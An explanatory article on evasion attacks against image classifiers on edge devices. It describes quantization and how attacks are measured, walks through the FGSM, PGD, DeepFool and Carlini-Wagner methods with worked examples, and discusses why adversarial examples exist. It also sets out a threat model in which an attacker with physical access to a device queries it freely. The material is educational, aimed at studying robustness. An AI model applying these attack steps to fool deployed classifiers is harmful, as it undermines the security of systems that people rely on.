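# Evasion attacks on image classifiers running on edge hardware

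## Image classifiers on small devices and the attacks on their inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "bird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples to match pictures to labels. Many run on the device that holds the camera (edge hardware) and send nothing to a server. For example, a phone can sort its own photographs, and a doorbell can check whether somebody is standing in front of it. *David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) notes that local processing exposes less private data and that the response time no longer depends on the available bandwidth.

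An evasion attack alters the input of a trained classifier so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (Maaroof, 2025) uses the textbook example of a computed pattern added to a photograph of a kitten. The network labels it "dog", though people still see a kitten. Evasion attacks are older than modern image recognition. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists attacks on spam filters from 2004 and dates the first effective gradient-based methods against neural networks to 2013.

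### From pixels to a label

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) represent a greyscale picture of h by w pixels as h × w numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, so even a tiny 32 by 32 picture has 3,072.

The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits a₁, a₂, … into class scores that are positive and add up to 1:

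score of class i = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

Logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "bird" give scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest score, here "cat".

Each possible picture corresponds to a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and a decision boundary is the surface where two labels tie for the highest score. A small change to a picture near a boundary can change its label.

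To find the direction of the push, an attacker uses the loss, a number from training that measures how badly the network did on a picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's score, so a score of 0.66 gives a loss of 0.42 and a score of 0.10 gives 2.30. Training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value. The resulting 3,072 slopes are the gradient with respect to the input. If the slope at one value is 5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. The fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack of this family, uses only the sign of each slope.

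### From the server to the device

Developers mostly train networks on servers in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which produces a full-precision model. To run on a device, the model must be converted into a compact file and executed by a runtime, a program on the device that runs the layers one after another. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes LiteRT, until recently called TensorFlow Lite, as the dominant framework and ExecuTorch, which belongs to the PyTorch family, as its rising competitor. The smallest chips need a special version, TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, which links only the operations that a given model uses and reserves one fixed block of memory at the start. Some other tools translate the whole network into C code instead of using an interpreter.

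Between training and device there is usually a step called quantization, which replaces the floating-point numbers with low-precision integers, most often of 8 bits. The rule for a real value x is

q = round(x/s) + z

The scale s is the distance, in real units, between two neighbouring integers. The zero-point z is the integer that represents the real number zero. If a layer's values run from −1.00 to 1.55 and the integers from 0 to 255, then s is 2.55/255 = 0.01 and z is 100. For the value 0.237, dividing by s and rounding gives 24, so the stored integer q is 24 + 100 = 124. Converting back with s × (q − z) gives 0.24, an error of 0.003. Within the range, the error is at most half of s. Results outside the integer range are set to the nearest end of it, so a value of 1.70, which would map to 270, is stored as 255 and converts back to 1.55.

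One network contains many such pairs. Developers commonly give each output channel of a layer's weights its own scale, and each layer's intermediate values (the activations) one shared scale. In post-training quantization, they choose these scales by running a small set of sample pictures through the trained network and recording the ranges that occur. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network is still learning, so that the weights adjust to reduce the harm from rounding. With either method, an 8-bit value takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one, and Abushahla and colleagues report that an 8-bit multiplication uses about a twentieth of the energy of a 32-bit one.

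Rounding matters for attacks because it turns a smooth response into a staircase whose slope is exactly zero on the flat part of each step, as Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking TinyML*.

Pruning shrinks a network by removing weights or entire channels that contribute little to the output, and developers can combine it with quantization. A pruned network computes a slightly different function from the original, so its decision boundaries may shift.

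### Phones, single-board computers and microcontrollers

Some edge devices have many thousands of times more memory than others. The microcontroller figures below come from the survey by Abushahla and colleagues.

| Device | Working memory | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Current phone | several gigabytes | floating-point and integer, often with a graphics processor and a neural accelerator |
| Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer | gigabytes | floating-point and integer |
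| STM32N6 microcontroller | 4.2 MB | 8-bit neural accelerator beside the main core |
| ST Nucleo-L452RE board | 160 kB | integer and single-precision floating-point, at 80 MHz |
| Raspberry Pi Pico (RP2040 microcontroller) | 264 kB | integer; floating-point only through slow software routines |

The Pico has little in common with the Raspberry Pi except the brand. A Raspberry Pi runs Linux and can execute a full-precision model without converting it to integers. Microcontrollers like those Costa and Pinto study typically have a single core and lack the virtual memory hardware that a Unix-like operating system requires.

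Quantization is close to obligatory for the devices at the bottom of the table. The Nucleo board has 512 kB of flash memory for the program and the weights together, and a network with 250,000 weights takes 1 MB at 32 bits per weight but 250 kB at 8 bits. The board also has 160 kB of working memory. One colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels takes up 111 kB of that in floating point, but 28 kB as 8-bit integers, before the first layer has produced any output.

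Phones also run quantized models to save space and battery. But Costa and Pinto stress that phones and graphics processors use different integer schemes and networks from microcontrollers, so a robustness result from one class of device does not necessarily apply to another.

### What the attacker changes, and by how much

Evasion attacks leave the model unchanged, unlike poisoning and bit-flip attacks. In poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. A bit-flip attack induces a hardware fault that changes the stored weights. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which covers language models on edge devices, argues that low numerical precision makes such attacks easier.

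NIST uses the word evasion broadly. Its real-world cases include more than 80,000 attempts in late 2020 to fool the identity checks of the company ID.me with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The experiments on small devices concern a narrower kind of evasion, in which an algorithm computes how to alter the picture. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original. An altered picture that the model labels wrongly is an adversarial example. The original class is the correct class of the unaltered picture, and the resulting class is the wrong class that the model gives the altered one.

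An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the class the attacker chose beforehand. Some targets are harder to reach than others, since turning a cat into a dog may take a much smaller change than turning it into a lorry. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same images to different resolutions and found that the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen target was modest and shrank as the number of pixels grew. Both kinds of adversarial example became easier to construct at higher resolution. Other things being equal, the small images that microcontrollers work with are therefore harder to attack.

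Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in three main ways. If a three-pixel greyscale image has values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and an altered version has 0.53, 0.20 and 0.76, the differences are 0.03, 0 and −0.04.

- L0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 0.04.

Changing only one pixel by 0.05 gives the same L2 with an L0 of 1 and an L∞ of 0.05. An attack that keeps one measure small can therefore be large by another. L2 also grows with the size of the picture. A change of 0.01 to every value gives an L2 of 0.55 for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels and 1.66 for one of 96 by 96, while L∞ stays at 0.01. Papers also count L0 in different ways, so their figures need checking before any comparison. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change,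 whereas Costa and Pinto report counts above 3,000 on pictures of 1,024 pixels, so they must be counting the values separately.

Most of the experiments on devices cap L∞, and this cap, ε, is the attack strength. Camera pictures usually store each value in 256 levels, so papers often write ε as a fraction such as 8/255, which allows each value to change by up to eight levels, or about 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner made a large ImageNet classifier mislabel pictures with a much smaller change, a single level, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also concede that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly.

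### What the attacker knows and holds

An attacker who knows a full-precision model's architecture and all its weights can compute the gradient exactly. For a quantized model, complete knowledge also includes every scale s and zero point z. But rounding makes the model's output a step function, whose gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, so the attacker has to convert the network back to floating point first.

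An attacker who sees only the class scores can estimate the gradient by querying the model twice for each pixel value, once with the value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h, and dividing the difference between the outputs by 2h. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs 6,144 queries for one complete gradient, so practical attacks probe a few values at a time, or try random changes and keep the ones that help.

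If the device reveals only the label, small changes to the picture usually don't affect the output. Attacks therefore start from a picture that the model already mislabels and move it towards the original picture, keeping it just beyond the decision boundary. Estimates of how many queries this takes differ. NIST says recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000, while Huckelberry and colleagues say two well-known attacks need thousands per picture. Attackers can also train a surrogate model to imitate the hidden one, compute adversarial examples on the surrogate, and use them against the hidden model, which is known as transfer.

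These levels are usually called white-box, gray-box and black-box, but the names are confusing because sources use them differently. Costa and Pinto call an attack gray-box when the attacker can see the scores. NIST calls the same attack black-box, along with attacks in which the attacker sees only labels.

An attacker at a distance can only place something in front of the camera, and lighting, angle and lens all interfere with a fine pattern. Huckelberry and colleagues instead assume temporary physical access to the device, enough to bypass the sensor and feed digital pictures straight into the chip's input lines, so every pixel arrives as the attacker computed it. The attacker reads the label from an output pin that switches when the device detects something, or infers it from power consumption or the timing of wireless packets. No online service monitors or limits the queries. At 30 pictures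 a second, the maximum rate of the sensor in their experiments, 1,000 queries take about 33 seconds if the network can classify pictures that fast.

This access does not necessarily reveal the weights, but an attacker who copies the firmware gains complete knowledge of the network. A manufacturer may ship the same network in every unit, so what an attacker learns from one doorbell could apply to all the others, many of which are difficult or impossible to update.

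### Accuracy before and after an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate should equal 100% minus adversarial accuracy, but papers define it in different ways.

If a model labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If it labels 36 of them correctly after an untargeted attack, its adversarial accuracy is 36%. Assuming the ten pictures it first got wrong stay wrong, the attack has changed 54 labels from correct to incorrect.

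- Counted over the 90 pictures that were right at first, the success rate is 54/90 = 60%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines it this way.
- Counted as all wrong answers over all pictures, it is 64/100 = 64%. The basic formula in Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, has this form, and it credits the attack with ten errors that the model made unaided. To avoid that, they run their attacks on a subset that every compared system labels correctly beforehand.
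- Counted as flipped pictures over all pictures, it is 54%.

Under the first definition, and with the same assumption about the ten, the success rate is 1 − (adversarial accuracy / clean accuracy). This reduces to 1 − adversarial accuracy only for a model with perfect clean accuracy, as *RobustBlack* (2024) points out.

Two models can rank differently depending on whether the results are calculated over all pictures or only over those classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a second model labels 60 of the 100 pictures correctly before the attack and 30 after it. Its adversarial accuracy is lower than the first model's, at 30% against 36%, but the attack also has a lower success rate over initially correct pictures, at 50% against 60%. Adversarial accuracy is the better measure of how often a device will be right under attack, while the success rate over initially correct pictures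 separates the effect of the attack from the mistakes the model makes anyway. In a targeted attack, a picture that ends up with a wrong label other than the target class lowers adversarial accuracy but does not count as a success.

All these figures depend on the attack that produced them. The goal is to measure the share of pictures whose classification no permitted perturbation can change, but computing it exactly is generally intractable. An attack gives only an upper limit on that share, because a better attack may change more classifications. For example, a defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded against it on every picture.

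Testing at a single value of ε can also mislead. Wang and colleagues warn that a high success rate at ε = 16/255 may simply reflect damage to the image, and they use 4/255 for their main tests. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots accuracy against perturbation size over the whole range, which shows where a model begins to fail and how quickly its accuracy falls.

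## How a computed perturbation changes the label from panda to gibbon

The best-known evasion attack on a neural network used a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They attacked GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with a score of 57.7%. After the researchers added a computed pattern too faint for people to see, GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%. The attack was untargeted, so the pattern was not computed to produce the label "gibbon" in particular.

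The attack strength ε was 0.007. GoogLeNet converts pictures to a scale wider than 0 to 1 before its first layer, and on that scale 0.007 is one grey level of an 8-bit picture. A pixel value stored as 120 therefore became 119 or 121. On a scale from 0 to 1, one grey level is 1/255, or 0.0039, and an ε of 0.007 would be nearly two levels, so two values of ε are comparable only if they refer to the same scale.

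Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had discovered the effect in deep networks a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 grey levels.

Gradient-based evasion is slightly older still. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used it to test several widely used kinds of classifier. Most earlier work had dealt with simple decision functions such as linear ones, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), from the same group. Gradient descent also worked against classifiers with curved decision boundaries.

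### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues computed the panda's perturbation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct class, θ the network's weights, J the loss and ∇x J its gradient with respect to the input. The attack has five steps.

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct class.
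2. Work backwards through the layers to get the slope at each pixel value, leaving the weights as they are.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope: +1, −1, or 0 if the slope is exactly zero.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the picture.
5. Clip the result, so that any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1.

For example, three pixels might have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99, with slopes of 5, −0.3 and 0.01. With ε = 0.03, the values become 0.53, 0.17 and 1.02, and clipping reduces the last to 1.00.

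Before clipping, the third value moved as far as the first by design, although its slope is 500 times smaller. The cap applies to each value separately, so moving one value less does not let another move further, and changing even a value with a small slope adds to the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values, no other perturbation under the same cap could raise it more.

FGSM also takes little compute, since it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, a classifier with a single layer mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked digits. A neural network with hidden layers mislabelled 89.4%, and its wrong answers had an average score of 97.6%.

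### Why 784 small changes add up

A linear classifier with made-up weights shows how such small steps can flip a label. MNIST pictures have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. Suppose the classifier decides between two classes by the gap between their logits:

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The correct class wins as long as the gap is positive. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the gap for one particular picture be 2.0, which gives the correct class a score of 0.88. The slope of the gap at each pixel is simply the pixel's weight. FGSM therefore lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, and each of these changes reduces the gap by 0.01 × ε. At ε = 0.3 the total is

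784 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 2.35

The correct class's score drops to 0.41 and the gap falls to −0.35, so the label flips. The flip begins when 784 × 0.01 × ε equals 2.0, at an ε of about 0.255.

If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.3, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of √784 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.084, so the gap will usually stay between about 1.9 and 2.1. Changing the label would take a sum about 24 standard deviations from zero. Both perturbations change every pixel by 0.3 and have the same L2 norm of 8.4, but the computed signs change the gap by 28 times the standard deviation of the random sum.

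Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so it weakens the attack when pixels do not have room to move by ε in the direction the attack needs. If all 784 values lie between 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes nothing at ε = 0.3. But almost all pixels in MNIST digits are ink or blank background, with values close to 1 or 0. If clipping blocked half the pixels from changing, the shift at ε = 0.3 would be only 1.18, and the label would not change until ε reached about 0.51.

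In a trained classifier, clipping probably blocks fewer than half of the attack's pixel changes. Ink mostly lies where the weights favour the correct digit, so the attack lowers those pixels, which have room to go down. It also raises blank pixels where ink would count against that digit, and these have room to go up.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the shift as ε × m × n, where ε is the cap on the change to each pixel value, m is the average weight size and n is the number of values. A larger picture has more values, so the shift grows even though the cap stays the same. GoogLeNet takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. With weights of 0.01, changing each value by one grey level would shift the gap by 5.9. Networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so in practice the shift grows more slowly than n. Still, the calculation fits the finding of Malekzadeh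 Goradel and colleagues that adversarial examples become easier to construct at higher resolution.

Computed perturbations are also far more effective than random noise against trained classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations for MNIST digits with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the classifiers mislabelled every altered digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as strong, made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%.

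### Aiming for a particular class

The panda attack raises the loss of the original class. A targeted attack lowers the loss of a target class t instead, so the picture moves against the gradient:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, t))

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, calls the two kinds of attack error-generic and error-specific evasion.

Both formulas give the same perturbation when there are only two classes, but they can give different ones when there are three or more. The picture from the previous section had scores of 0.66 for "cat", 0.24 for "dog" and 0.10 for "bird". The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is that class's score, minus 1 for the class whose loss it is. Raising the loss of "cat" therefore pushes the cat logit down with a weight of 0.34 and pushes "dog" up with 0.24 and "bird" up with 0.10, so the picture will tend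 to move towards "dog". The targeted attack instead lowers the loss of "bird", which pushes the bird logit up with a weight of 0.90, but it also has to push down both the original class, "cat", with 0.66 and the runner-up, "dog", with 0.24.

A single step often fails to reach a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner gave FGSM a random target for each picture and searched for a value of ε that worked. FGSM reached the target for 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of pictures from CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and 2% of ImageNet pictures. Repeating the step in small increments raised these rates to 100%, 100% and 99%.

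Some class pairs need a larger perturbation than others because the distance to a boundary depends on two quantities: how far the original class leads the other class, and how fast that lead shrinks as the picture moves. In a linear classifier, the shortest L2 distance is the first divided by the second:

distance to class k = (logit of original class − logit of k) / ‖difference between their weights‖

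Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2.0 and "lorry" by 3.0. If the lead over "dog" shrinks by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, that boundary is 4.0 away. If the lead over "lorry" shrinks by up to 1.5 per unit, its boundary is only 2.0 away, so "lorry" is the easier target despite its lower score. When ε caps the change to each pixel, the lead is instead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. In the 784-pixel example that sum is 7.84, which again gives 2.0/7.84 = 0.255.

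Carlini and Wagner found that changing the label of a CIFAR-10 image took an average L2 perturbation of 0.17 for the easiest target class, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. On MNIST, the averages were 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The hardest digit change was perhaps from a 7 to a 6, one of the few cases in which a person could see the difference.

Some classes also cover more of the space of possible images than others. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The network gave the result the chosen label in every attempt for frog and truck, but in only 24.7% of attempts for aeroplane.

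### Many small steps instead of one

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole distance ε. This causes no problem in a linear classifier, where the slopes are the same everywhere, but in a neural network they change as the pixels change, so a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it further on.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way:

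next x = project(current x + α · sign(∇x J(θ, current x, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. It also clips values to between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can reach 0.53 in three steps, and a fourth step in the same direction leaves it there. If the slope changes sign after the first step, the pixel's value moves back toward 0.50, whereas FGSM would have moved it to 0.53 in one step. Attackers often start from a random point within the permitted range, and may run the attack several times from different points.

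*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. It caps the change at eight grey levels (ε = 8/255), and PGD moves two levels per step. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under each attack.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
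| Ten times wider, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider, trained on FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The wider network classifies 32.7% of the pictures correctly under FGSM but only 3.5% under twenty PGD steps with the same ε, so testing with FGSM alone would overstate its robustness. Adding a small random shift before the single FGSM step reduces accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%, which suggests that the gradient at the original picture is not an especially good guide to the surrounding region.

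The network in the last row learned from FGSM adversarial examples, a simple form of adversarial training. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, yet it labelled pictures attacked with FGSM correctly more often than clean ones. That is a warning sign, because an attack should not make the task easier. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label from the pattern.

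One step is sometimes enough to fool a classifier. On MNIST, with a cap of 0.3, FGSM cut a network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. At small values of ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar adversarial examples.

PGD can also get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a perturbation elsewhere in the permitted range would raise it further. Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures per dataset. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that other attacks that use only the gradient will not do much better. An isolated, much worse perturbation that gradient steps fail to find could still exist, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on accuracy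 under the worst permitted perturbation.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD attempt to change the label with a perturbation no larger than a fixed ε, whereas minimum-distance attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes it. Szegedy and colleagues' original attack on AlexNet was a minimum-distance attack that used a general-purpose optimisation method to search for an image close to the unmodified one and with a low loss for the target class.

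*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a faster, untargeted version. DeepFool computes every class's logit and its gradient at the current picture, then treats the network as linear. It uses the distance formula above to find the nearest boundary and moves the picture straight to it. The real boundary is curved, so the label may not have changed yet, in which case DeepFool computes new gradients and moves the picture again. Once the label has changed, it enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the picture is past the boundary. In the 784-pixel example, it would need one step, with an L2 norm of 2.0/0.28 = 7.14.

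On GoogLeNet, the L2 norm of DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, but DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per picture and FGSM took 80. The size comparison somewhat favours DeepFool because it uses L2, which DeepFool minimises, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for all pictures, large enough for FGSM to succeed on 90% of them, so pictures close to a decision boundary were changed more than necessary. But DeepFool also found slightly smaller perturbations than Szegedy and colleagues' earlier method, which minimises L2 too. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took about a second per picture, compared with more than 50 seconds for the earlier method.

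Carlini and Wagner's attack is slower than DeepFool and more thorough. Its L2 version searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class, with a lower limit of −κ. With κ = 0, f is positive while another class is ahead and reaches zero when the target class catches up. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target class leads by that margin.

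The constant c sets the weight given to reaching the target class relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too low, the image barely changes, and if it is too high, the search reaches the target class quickly but with an unnecessarily large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeat the search for about 20 values of c and look for the smallest that works. They also write each pixel value as a function that can only return numbers between 0 and 1, which removes the need for clipping. At the end they round the pixel values to whole grey levels. If rounding undoes the attack, they adjust single pixel values until it works again.

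The attack in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" uses logits because the slope of cross-entropy varies greatly during the search. In the paper's tests, the average slope was about one millionth near the original picture, where the network is confident, and about a half near the closest adversarial example. If c, the weight on the loss, is large enough to start changing the picture, it is far too large near the decision boundary.

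The extra computation produces smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 distortion of 0.17 for the easiest target class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On MNIST, the figures were 1.36 and 2.11. Most of Carlini and Wagner's attacks took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones, but never more than a few minutes per image.

A list of smallest perturbations also gives the adversarial accuracy at any ε, if the attack minimises L∞ rather than L2. This accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. One run of a minimum-distance attack can therefore give the curve of accuracy against ε, while PGD needs a separate run for each point.

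### Too linear, or trained on patterns people do not see?

Researchers still disagree about why networks have adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks are so non-linear that they contain small "pockets" of wrong labels, which random noise almost never hits. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like the linear classifier with 784 inputs, partly because developers choose nearly linear functions to make training easier.

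Szegedy and colleagues' own measurements fit the linear explanation fairly well. A linear classifier mislabelled every MNIST training digit at an average change of 0.062 per pixel, and two networks with hidden layers did so at 0.058 and 0.065. If strong non-linearity were the cause, the linear classifier should have been much harder to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a network's ten logits for one digit as ε varied. The curves were piecewise linear, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε, so the adversarial examples filled a broad region. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9.

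For contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network whose units respond only to images close to a stored pattern, which makes it highly nonlinear. It mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was only 1.2%. It was also a poor classifier in general.

The results of Mądry and colleagues show that the linear explanation is good close to the original picture and gets worse as ε grows. If the loss were linear over the whole permitted range, PGD could not beat FGSM, but it did so by a wide margin with a cap of eight grey levels. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that point partly against the original gradient.

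Linearity explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that let changes people can't see switch the label from panda to gibbon. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the weights respond to real patterns in the data. Training rewards a network only for correct labels, so the network learns to use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people don't notice.

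"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It codes the two classes as y = +1 and y = −1 and distinguishes features by two averages over the data.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means that it tends to point to the correct class.
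- A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker picks the most damaging permitted perturbation for every picture.

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. If 2.0 were a typical gap, the logit gap in the 784-pixel example would be such a feature, apart from the scaling, because it points to the correct class on clean pictures and an attacker with ε = 0.3 can reverse it. The two explanations are compatible because linearity describes how the attacker reverses the feature, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why the network relies on it.

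"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with a training set that looks mislabelled. The researchers took each training picture, for example a dog, picked a class at random, for example "cat", and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network label the picture "cat". They then stored the picture under "cat". To a person, the new set is a collection of normal pictures with mostly wrong labels. But a new network trained only on this set achieved good accuracy on unaltered test pictures, including real cats. If the perturbations had merely exploited quirks of one network, training on them could not have helped another network recognise real cats.

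In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to both in the same way. The new picture contained mostly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. When they repeated the procedure with a non-robust network, the classifier did well on clean pictures but had almost no resistance to attacks. Both classifiers had the same kind of training, so the difference must have come from the data.

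If Ilyas and colleagues are right, different networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same fragile patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples often transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to the networks' linearity and to the similar weights that networks learn when trained for the same task. In their test, when a network and a single-layer classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example computed on the network, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

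Non-robust features are probably not the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that helps it classify ordinary pictures. They claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, unless its training discourages it from using them.

It is also unclear how invisible these patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. This suggests that people can pick up some of what the network responds to, although guessing the label correctly doesn't mean they see a gibbon.

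In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis conclude that at least one cause of adversarial examples is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, and they think it might be the main one. Two neurons can hold two features at right angles, so changing one doesn't affect the other. With a third feature, the three can at best point 120 degrees apart, and raising one by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. In a large layer, an attacker can shift one feature by changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it slightly. That would explain why perturbations look like noise rather than parts of a gibbon.

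*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) combines this with the linear explanation: linearity makes gradient attacks work, and the way features overlap determines which directions a network is sensitive to. The paper also notes that researchers in the field do not expect a single explanation to cover every case.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to the features described by Ilyas and colleagues. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In its experiment, the network dropped exactly the non-robust features. But the experiment used synthetic data, built so that the researchers knew in advance which features were robust, and there is no list of robust features for photographs of pandas.

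## Attack strength and accuracy for handwritten digits on a Raspberry Pi

In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) at AIShield, a Bosch unit for AI security, tested the one-step attack from the panda experiment, which had involved no edge device, on a Raspberry Pi. They used a convolutional network, the usual kind for pictures, which slides small filters across the image. Its accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits was 99.3%.

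They computed the FGSM perturbations on a workstation with an Nvidia graphics card, using the network's own weights. Then they converted the network to the TensorFlow Lite format and ran it on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, which has a 64-bit ARM processor with four cores and 1 GB of memory. The table gives the share of digits whose label the attack flipped on the Pi. The grey levels in the middle column are correct if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST.

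| Attack strength ε | Largest change in grey levels, out of 255 | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 2.5% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 4.3% |
| 0.08 | 20.4 | 16.3% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 24.5% |
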